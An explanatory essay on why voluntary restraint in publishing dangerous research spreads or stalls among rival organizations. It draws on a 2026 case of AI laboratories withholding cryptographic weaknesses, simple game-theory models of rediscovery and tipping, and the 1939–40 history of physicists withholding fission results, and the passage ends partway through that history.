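# Why voluntary publication restraint spreads or stalls among competing research organizations

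## What is voluntary publication restraint?

Voluntary publication restraint means choosing to withhold, delay, redact or limit access to something one is legally free to publish. Research organizations do this because publication might help someone cause harm, or because they have agreed to let another group publish first. Whether the restraint lasts depends a good deal on what their rivals do. Suppose a laboratory has a result that could help attackers, and a rival is probably a few months behind. If the laboratory publishes, attackers and defenders learn of the result at the same time. If it doesn't, defenders may gain some time, but the rival may find the same result, publish it and get the credit.

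Anthropic and OpenAI faced roughly this choice in 2026. Both are frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". How long the others will need is a guess, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. (The NSA is the National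 Security Agency, the US government's code-breaking and eavesdropping service.)

A result like this is dual-use, a term the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* applies to research that is potentially both beneficial and harmful. Its example is a pair of papers from late 2011 on genetic changes that make a deadly influenza strain spread more easily. The findings might improve preparations for a pandemic, but they might also make one more likely. Knowledge of a weakness in a cipher is also dual-use, since it can help attackers break the cipher and help defenders decide what to replace. Which side gains more from publication varies by field, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns against assuming that a disclosure norm that suits one field will also suit AI.

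In the same week as the joint statement, Anthropic did publish a new attack on lattice-based cryptography, a family of methods that should withstand quantum computers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need quantum resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems. The withheld weaknesses affect some standards in use now, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat...’* (Johnson, 2026). The companies have not stated their criterion for withholding results, but this difference is the obvious candidate.

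### Forms of restraint

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) separates three things that a research group can vary: what it releases, when, and to whom. Most restraint takes one of four forms.

- Delay changes the date. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*, reported.
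- Redaction changes the content. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives aggregate results on how far AI models help beginners with risky biology, and omits any operational detail.
- Restricted access changes the audience. Google gave its model Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
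- Silence means telling the public nothing at all. AI companies and the US government began talking privately about encryption in the summer of 2026, and the secret held for months, as VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, recounted.

The forms of restraint overlap. Since December, the encryption case has looked more like an extreme redaction, because the public knows that the weaknesses exist but almost nothing else about them. A group that delays publication can set a fixed date, review the risk every couple of months, or wait for an event, such as someone else replicating the work. It can also release weaker versions first and stronger ones later, which is a choice about both timing and content.

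Redacting details cannot remove a hazard that comes from a study's main finding. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI models can bring people with little bioscience training up to expert level or beyond, and that finding may itself give someone the idea of misusing them. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard, as distinct from the hazard of a usable tool or a detailed recipe. Only withholding the finding would avoid it. The paper acknowledges this but defends publication because concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to govern it.

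In doubtful cases, a group has reason to hold back its research because it can always release the work later but can never recall it, as Crootof (2019) observed in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. Crootof added that anyone who follows this reasoning strictly will be unable to publish anything, since nobody can rule out every future misuse.

### Classification, trade secrecy and stopped research

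Under legal classification, the state decides what can be published. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publishing patent applications with national security implications, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. The government can also forbid inventors from using their inventions, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). An inventor under such an order has no choice, and so is not exercising voluntary restraint.

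The encryption case is close to the line between voluntary and mandatory restraint. The NSA asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and is now weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings, Geo News reported. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. A company that complies with a request is still acting voluntarily, though it may suspect that refusing would bring the rules sooner. If the rules become binding, the restraint will no longer be voluntary, but it might not be more effective. Security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort is doomed because foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not.

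Trade secrecy looks like voluntary restraint from outside, but its motive is to keep an advantage over competitors. It is also the older practice in AI. Researchers who withheld AI results in 2018 usually did so to protect intellectual property, according to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Few laboratories published enough code, data and detail for others to replicate their work easily, often for practical or commercial reasons (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*). A laboratory may want both to prevent harm and to protect its advantage, or it may exaggerate a danger to excuse a profitable secret, so its stated reasons are not enough to establish its motive.

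Stopping research is different from withholding publication because it leaves no result to withhold. Anthropic delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Decades earlier, the voluntary guidelines on recombinant DNA from the Asilomar conference prohibited certain especially dangerous experiments, whether or not anyone meant to publish them. The same worry often leads to both responses. In a survey of life scientists described in Inside Defense's *Dual Awareness*, some respondents had not communicated results and some had dropped projects or broken off collaborations, though no rule required it.

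Withholding a result sets a laboratory back far less than stopping work does, because the laboratory still has the knowledge and can use it to protect its own systems. A source in the Geo News story said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, a large part of a 90-day lead, and none of that delay came from keeping findings unpublished. Goldwasser accepts caution in disclosure but rejects slowing discovery, arguing that mathematical results will not stay inside national borders or a handful of laboratories.

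Publication restraint is voluntary if the law leaves an organization free to publish, even when funders or journals put pressure on it. A funder can make a grant conditional on a risk assessment, as Crootof proposed for AI research, and a journal can refuse a paper or ask for cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* lists review by funding agencies and scrutiny by publishers among the policy options, along with classification and self-regulation by scientists. A laboratory that defies its funder or journal loses money or prestige but breaks no law, and it can look for another funder or post the paper online. Being able to post online considerably reduces the journal's influence. Policy tends to focus on formal publication, as the National Academies' *Committee Findings* (2017) observed, while scientific information also spreads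 through conference talks, preprint servers and informal conversation. A company that pays for its own research and releases its own models may have no funder or journal to answer to.

### Why scientists normally publish

Restraint goes against the way science rewards people. *In Search of Outstanding Research Advances* (2020) quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1957 that recognition goes to those who make original contributions to the common stock of knowledge. *Publish or impoverish* (2017) recounts his view that science can reward an achievement only if others recognize it. So a laboratory that withholds a discovery adds nothing to the common stock and earns no scientific credit for it. If a rival publishes first, most people will regard the rival as the discoverer.

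Researchers may give up more by delaying publication in some fields than in others. In interviews for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), astronomers linked first-author papers to recognition, which matters most early in a career, and recognition to grants and good posts. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) compared theories of citation with citation data and found that, in some areas but not others, a scientist who wants to be well cited does better to write the first paper than the best one.

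Publication also lets other people check the work. Readers can check a mathematical proof from the text itself, but to check an experiment they need code, data and a description of the method, and *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) classifies 94% of the 2024 papers at five leading AI conferences as empirical. Cryptographers depend on checking even more, because they trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. When a laboratory withholds a weakness it has found, outsiders cannot confirm that the laboratory has judged its severity correctly.

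When research is withheld, outsiders may guess at what it contains. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned in 2019 that restricting release could cause confusion or even panic by making advances seem more threatening than they are. Something close to this happened in December 2026, when neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards. Johnson describes people online speculating that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, two of the main methods in use, were badly compromised and that banks were days or weeks from exposure. After a week of this speculation, the companies issued their joint statement.

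Withholding work can also hurt a company's recruitment and sales. Researchers build careers on published work, so an employer who keeps their best results secret has to offer them something else. Companies often make money from an AI model by releasing it, and a model that only selected users can reach brings in less than one on general sale. Smaller research groups also lose the chance to build on the withheld work, and the few organizations that have it gain more control over where the field goes.

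### What counts as spreading or stalling

A practice can spread in one sense and fail in another, so it helps to measure three things separately.

Adoption is the share of rivals that take up the practice, counting only those able to produce the same kind of result. If three laboratories could find a certain flaw and all three agree to keep it quiet, it will probably stay secret. If thirty could find it, the same three agreements achieve little, because any of the other twenty-seven may publish. A rival that could produce the result but has not agreed to withhold it is called a holdout. Adoption stalls when the practice stops spreading before it reaches the holdouts.

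Compliance is how far adopters do what they said they would. It stalls when they publish anyway, leak, or quietly narrow what they count as dangerous. Compliance is the hardest of the three to measure. After the US government asked the AI companies to pause their encryption work, it was unclear whether all of them did, according to VandeHei, even though the request went to only a handful of firms in close contact with the government.

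Duration is how long the practice lasts, and it should be judged against the time defenders need. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which does not share the newly found weaknesses, in the first half of 2027. Other organizations may take longer. If the 90-day estimate is roughly right, a rival could repeat the discovery before the move is complete. Restraint stalls on duration when it lapses while the danger remains, but not when a laboratory publishes after everyone has fixed the flaw.

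Four factors might explain why some practices do well on these measures and others badly. A first mover is the first organization to publicly hold something back and invite others to do the same. It gives rivals an example to copy, but is alone at a disadvantage until one of them does. Reciprocity means holding back on condition that rivals do too, which protects each laboratory from being the only one at a disadvantage. Verification means checking that a rival really is holding back, which is difficult because outsiders can't easily tell whether it is withholding results or has none to publish. Competitive pressure is the credit, staff or customers a laboratory could gain by publishing while others hold back.

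Under that pressure, an organization that acts first and alone may achieve little by its sacrifice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a related problem, the pace of research rather than its publication. Every laboratory in the model starts with a research share of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When one laboratory alone cuts its share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to every laboratory.

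## When is holding back worthwhile if a rival may publish?

When a laboratory withholds a dangerous result, the extra time defenders get depends on how many rivals have not adopted restraint and how fast they work. A small model compares that time with what the laboratory loses by withholding. It also helps explain why rivals tend to adopt restraint all at once or not at all.

### How long a secret lasts

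Suppose one laboratory has found a weakness and *m* holdouts are looking for it. Each holdout finds it at a constant rate of *r* a year and publishes at once. If the holdouts work independently, their rates add up to *mr* a year, and the secret lasts an average of 1/(*mr*) years before one of them publishes. With *r* = 0.25, that average is four years for one holdout, two years for two, 1.33 years for three and one year for four.

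To decide whether that is long enough, the laboratory has to measure its own losses in years of secrecy too. Suppose it loses as much by holding back as it would gain from 1.5 years of secrecy. Restraint is then worthwhile if 1/(*mr*) is greater than 1.5, which at *r* = 0.25 means two holdouts or fewer. With three, the laboratory does better to publish, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

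Defenders care less about the average than about whether the secret will last until a particular repair is finished. The chance that nobody publishes within *t* years is e^(−*mrt*). For a 90-day repair, *t* is about 0.247.

| Holdouts | Average secrecy at *r* = 0.25 | Worth a cost of 1.5 years? | Chance of lasting 90 days at *r* = 0.25 | Chance of lasting 90 days at *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
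| 4 | 1 year | No | 78% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1.33 years | No | 83% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2 years | Yes | 88% | 5% |
| 1 | 4 years | Yes | 94% | 23% |

At *r* = 6, each holdout takes two months on average to publish. AI tools may make the search for software flaws that fast. The first of four such holdouts would publish after about 15 days on average. Defenders would have to complete the repair in under four days to restore a 78% chance of finishing in time.

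The value of 0.25 can be compared with data on software vulnerabilities. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities for flaws that two separate parties had reported. The annualized rates ran from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system. They contrast this with a RAND Corporation study that found 5.76% over a year and less than 1% within 90 days. In the model, the Android rate corresponds to an *mr* of about 0.25, so all the other people searching Android were together about as fast as one of the holdouts above.

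That comparison makes secrecy look somewhat better than it is. The records end once the public knows of a flaw, so they miss anyone who would have found it later. The longer a flaw stays unrepaired, the more chances others have to find it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found that rediscovery was less likely in stable releases than in development versions, even though more people were searching the stable releases. But those searchers also had slightly less time before a patch arrived. All of these numbers come from people working mostly without today's AI.

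### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose there are five laboratories, each with the same rate of 0.25 and the same cost of 1.5 years. A laboratory should publish if at least three of the other four won't hold back. If two or more will, it should hold back too, and so should everyone else. There are therefore two stable outcomes, all five publishing or all five holding back, with a tipping point between them. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

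Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, define a tipping set as a group whose switch makes switching the best response for everyone outside it. Among the five laboratories, the smallest tipping set has two members. One laboratory isn't enough, because each of the others still faces three holdouts. The two that go first take a risk, because until another laboratory follows, each gives up 1.5 years for a secret that will last only 1.33. Heal and Kunreuther suggest that side payments or regulation could bring such a group to move, which would be much easier for a regulator than moving every laboratory.

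A few laboratories that publish no matter what can remove the others' reason to hold back. In *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), a stag hunt with enough committed defectors in effect becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Here, three such laboratories are enough, because the remaining two can never expect more than 1.33 years from holding back. If only two always publish, the other three can still sustain restraint among themselves.

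In a prisoner's dilemma, each organization does best by publishing whatever the others do, but when all publish, all end up worse off than if they had all held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of a player's payoffs, from best to worst: defecting (here, publishing) alone, both cooperating (holding back), both defecting, and cooperating alone.

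The five laboratories could face a prisoner's dilemma if defenders needed only a year to make each flaw harmless. Suppose each laboratory finds a different flaw and nobody rediscovers anyone else's. Withholding a flaw then gives all five laboratories one year of useful secrecy, but the finder gives up something worth 1.5 years of that secrecy to it. Each laboratory is therefore half a year better off publishing its own flaw, however many of the others withhold theirs. If all five withhold, each gets five years of protection and comes out 3.5 years ahead, whereas if all five publish, each gets nothing. A laboratory that publishes while the other four withhold gains four years, and one that withholds while the other four publish loses half a year.

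Recruiting more participants can't solve this because the temptation to publish never shrinks, but repetition might. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. If the other four laboratories will respond to one breach by publishing everything from then on, a laboratory that publishes gains 0.5 once and loses 3.5 in every later round. It therefore does better to hold back if the chance of a further round is always above one in eight.

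In an assurance game, the obstacle to cooperation is doubt that the others will cooperate. Askell and colleagues write the condition for cooperating as *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the probability that the other party cooperates, *a* and *b* are the payoffs from cooperating when the other party does and doesn't, and *c* and *d* are the payoffs from defecting in the same two cases. For example, a laboratory might expect either two of its four rivals to hold back or none, with the payoff from publishing set at zero. Holding back gains it half a year if the two join and loses it half a year if they don't, so the chance that they join must be above one half. If it expects either three to join or none, the possible gain is 2.5 years and the possible loss is still half a year, so it should hold back at any chance above one in six.

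### Where the assumptions fail

Rivals seldom make discoveries at the same rate. Suppose one makes 0.7 a year on average and three others make 0.1 each. The total is still 1, so if none of them holds back, the secret lasts a year on average. If the fast rival agrees to hold back, that rises to 3.33 years. If only the three slow ones agree, it rises to 1.43, and restraint still isn't worth a cost of 1.5. An agreement with many signatories can therefore do little to prolong secrecy if the fastest rival hasn't signed. Heal and Kunreuther prove a similar result in general terms. If each party's switch affects all the others equally, and by an amount that doesn't depend on who has already switched, the smallest tipping set consists of the parties whose switch most changes everyone else's incentives.

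Rival groups' discoveries are also unlikely to be independent of each other. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before two groups found it within days of each other. Herr and colleagues observe that many rediscoveries come from people using similar or even identical tools. In their Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, though this is partly because rediscoveries stopped being counted once a flaw was patched. Whatever led a laboratory to a result, such as a new tool or a recent paper, may well have led its rivals toward it too.

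A laboratory often can't tell whether it is in the slow case or the fast one. If it considers *r* = 0.25 and *r* = 6 equally likely to be the rate for all four holdouts, its secret has a 39% chance of lasting 90 days. If the secret does last that long, the probability that the slow rate is the true one rises above 99%. A laboratory that has kept a secret for three months therefore has more reason to continue than it had to start, which is a reason to review the decision over time.

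A constant rate is a poor assumption when a rival is doing the same work a fixed time behind. If a single holdout takes 90 days on average to publish, at a constant rate, the secret has a 37% chance of lasting 90 days. If the rival is reliably 90 days behind, the secret is fairly safe until about day 90 and is then lost almost at once. A fixed lag may be the better assumption for AI laboratories, because their models improve along broadly similar lines.

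A first mover also has to say publicly that it is holding something back, which hints to rivals that there is something to find. If the announcement doubles *r* to 0.5, restraint is worthwhile only if at most one rival holds out, so the first mover must win over three of its four rivals instead of two. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI revealed little, but it did alert cryptographers that there are weaknesses worth looking for.

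The model also leaves out anyone who finds the result and uses it secretly. Holding the result back then no longer protects against its use, but the laboratory still doing so may never find out.

### The unilateralist's curse

The reasoning so far assumes that laboratories judge the danger correctly and publish out of self-interest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that too much can be published even without self-interest, because laboratories can misjudge the danger. The paper considers *N* agents who all want what is best for everyone, each able to act alone. If an action is harmful and each agent independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if five laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication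 safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes.

This resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and overpays. Here the most optimistic laboratory decides for everybody. The 41% figure assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five always made the same mistake, it would fall back to 10%.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that breaking it would do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to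 say whether the staff were wrong.

Under the proposed remedy, a principle of conformity, agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. Each laboratory could ask what publication would be worth if its own estimate were the most favourable of all. In an example where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an agent with one peer should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54, and an agent with three peers only if it exceeds 1. The five laboratories could also vote, and publishing only when a majority thinks it safe would cut the chance of a wrong publication from 41% to under 1%.

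Laboratories can't vote on whether to publish a result without learning something about it, so holding a vote partly discloses the result. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this, and one of their norms avoids the problem by having each agent guess how a majority would vote. Guessing will do little to correct a laboratory that is confident everyone would agree with it.

A group that lets its most cautious party decide risks the opposite error, suppressing results that are safe to publish. Suppose publication is safe and each of the five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If any one of them can veto, they suppress a useful result 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in the opposite direction, so their principle does not support a veto, though people who invoke it to stop something may forget that.

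*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and rejects any general principle of conformity because it would slow progress. The post argues that people already have plenty of reasons to defer, from loyalty to fear of punishment, and lists unilateralists who did much good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It also lists Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983, although Petrov held back. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised the same worry, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that if other pressures once held people back too much, the curse may have helped offset them while still being a bias.

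The objection seems right about science in general but weaker for dangerous results. The post holds that people already understand the harms of weapons technology and that well-meaning unilateralists hardly matter there, but the hydrogen bomb article is a fair counterexample. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, draws a sensible line. A chemist with a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. The curse matters most where no later check will catch a mistake, and Armstrong names rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. There is often no such check once a dangerous result is published.

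### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Keeping a result secret for a year may do a lot of good, no good, or even harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether a given publication would do more for those who want to misuse it or for those trying to stop them. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew, whether a fix exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

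There is a reasonable case for publishing a software flaw once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may already know about a given one.

Other fields lack one or more of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace locks by hand in buildings all over the world, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Publishing nuclear weapons research favors attackers even more, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Research on a virus falls somewhere in between, depending largely on whether anyone can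 make a vaccine in time.

Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is closer to research on locks than on software, because the weaknesses it exposes are harder to patch. Their example is a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on examples and general properties of the field rather than measurements, but it is hard to dispute that some weaknesses can't be patched.

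In the rediscovery model, how much secrecy is worth, and for how long, depends on whether a fix exists and how quickly it can be installed. Keeping a software flaw secret stops being useful once most users have the patch. Where no fix exists, secrecy stays useful for as long as it lasts, but if some organizations don't hold back, the secret will get out and restraint only postpones the harm. A weakness in a cipher falls in between, because replacements exist but take a long time to install.

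Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will publish soon anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya report this as a common reason to doubt that withholding works, but they counter that even a short delay is valuable if it gives others time to build defences. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to leave this argument out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

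In the assurance game, laboratories that expect each other to publish all do so, which confirms their expectations and keeps them publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe's question directs them toward the better outcome, in which they all hold back. But a laboratory that holds back alone while four others publish still gives up 1.5 years to gain one.

### What the model predicts for the four factors

The first laboratory to announce restraint should matter most when the field is close to its tipping point. Among the five equal laboratories, it takes two announcements to change anyone's best choice, and the second changes everyone's. A first mover that was the fastest searcher can matter even far from the tipping point, because its promise removes most of the danger. First movers also do better in fields where the announcement reveals little.

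Reciprocity makes going first less risky. Each laboratory can make its promise to hold back conditional on at least two others promising the same, with the promises taking effect when the third laboratory signs. No laboratory then bears the burden of 1.33 years of secrecy alone. In an assurance game, this should be enough to start restraint and sustain it without punishment, because laboratories that have joined prefer to stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, the laboratories also need to expect further rounds in which they can retaliate.

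A laboratory that breaks its promise by publishing in its own name exposes itself, which makes verification easier here than in many agreements. But rivals can't check beforehand whether it will keep the promise once it has something to publish. A laboratory will hold back only if it trusts at least two rivals to do the same, so it can doubt two of them if all four have promised, but neither if only two have. At *r* = 6, one rival that doesn't hold back cuts the average time a result stays secret to two months, so holding back is worthwhile only if all four keep their promises.

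Competitive pressure affects how much a laboratory loses by holding back. If the loss falls from 1.5 years to 0.75, the laboratory should withhold even with four holdouts, and its choice no longer depends on rivals. If the loss rises to 4.5 years, publishing is better with even a single holdout. Part of the loss is the credit a rival would take by publishing first. That part shrinks as more rivals hold back, so the real tipping point may come a little sooner than in the model. But competition also leads rivals to put more people and computers on the same problem, which raises *r* and shortens the time the result stays secret.

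## Why did nuclear physicists fail to keep silent in 1939 and succeed in 1940?

In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons might split more atoms in a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Physicists tried twice to keep results on chain reactions out of the journals. The spring 1939 attempt failed within weeks, but the one in 1940 stopped nearly all American publication on fission until after the war.

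### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he urged British physicists in 1935 to share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few countries. The physicists found secrecy alien to science and, because Szilard had patented his ideas, suspected him of wanting money.

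After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep silent. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

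On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said that American physicists were discussing whether to hold back their papers. He asked for no promise, and said he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. Joliot's group waited some weeks for the cable, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and reported in *Nature* in mid-March that fission releases neutrons.

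Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Within days, Szilard and another Hungarian émigré, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority and arranged to ask the journal for a delay. Then they heard about the French paper, and Fermi thought there was nothing left to keep secret.

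Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought continued silence would force Joliot to join, since Columbia could read the Paris results without revealing its own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took a few weeks to decide.

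Szilard and his friends used the time to recruit. On March 31, the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Hans Halban, a member of Joliot's group. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but editors would hold each paper until they were sure that printing it would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* to cooperate. Niels Bohr, head of the Copenhagen institute, agreed, though he doubted that a fission bomb was feasible. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed. The organizers also recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

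Joliot replied on April 5 that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because a press service had already reported the Carnegie group's work on neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless, delayed kind and that the Carnegie group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot cabled back that he would publish. His group's next paper, in *Nature*, on April 22, put the number of neutrons at between three and four per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

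Pegram decided that Columbia should publish too, partly because Rabi had mistakenly concluded that its results were no longer secret. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew them, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence. The campaign delayed Szilard's own paper by two weeks, from the April 1 issue to the April 15 issue, according to a card in his correspondence with Tate and Mitchell of the *Physical Review*.

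The second French paper had some of the effects Szilard had feared. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government, and in Germany two groups of scientists separately wrote to the authorities. Both countries soon had official research programs.

### Why Joliot refused

Joliot explained himself to Szilard in a letter of April 19. He accepted the principle of a pact but wrote that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He added that newspapers and journals in France and abroad had already explained how much energy fission might yield, and that he had no other reasons.

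Joliot's colleagues later remembered several more reasons for publishing. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, and feared that those who broke it would surpass them. They also needed money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, and might not get it unless they published first. They expected that privately circulated papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

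Both accounts include the worry that too few others would hold back, as in an assurance game. The need for money is a different kind of obstacle, because if the group could raise funds only by publishing, it might have preferred to publish even when every other laboratory kept silent.

Joliot was right that the general idea was already public. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of the public reaction, describes the possibility of a hugely destructive bomb as common knowledge in 1939. But the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished when he refused, and only Columbia and Paris had been trying to measure it. An agreement between the two might have kept the number out of print for a while.

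### Holding back one paper at a time

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. American physicists kept publishing almost as before. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to organize secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists extra for the publications they would give up, but the committee did very little. At its meeting on April 27, 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

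Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a long paper in February 1940 on how to build a reactor from uranium and carbon, and asked the journal not to print it yet. He did this partly to bargain with the government. He had told Albert Einstein that he would publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Einstein warned of this in a letter that an intermediary forwarded to President Roosevelt. By late May, Szilard could tell Tate, the journal's editor, that the chairman of the government's uranium committee had asked for a delay.

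Szilard also persuaded one of Fermi's students to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Then Fermi finished measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and carbon turned out to absorb very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard and Fermi complied.

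The American measurement of carbon's neutron absorption was probably the most valuable result anyone withheld. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Maurer, in *Self-Governance in Science*, argues that this choice largely explains why Germany never built a working reactor. Weart says only that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Weart's more cautious claim seems right, since the Germans made the mistake themselves and American silence only left it uncorrected.

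In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and although Turner didn't realize it, he had described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to delay publication. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had carried out the first and most essential step of that process. They had not seen how their work related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

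### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had talked at length about secrecy with Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner. In the spring of 1940, having recently been elected to the National Academy of Sciences, he proposed a censorship committee at the Academy's National Research Council. Around the start of June he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative.

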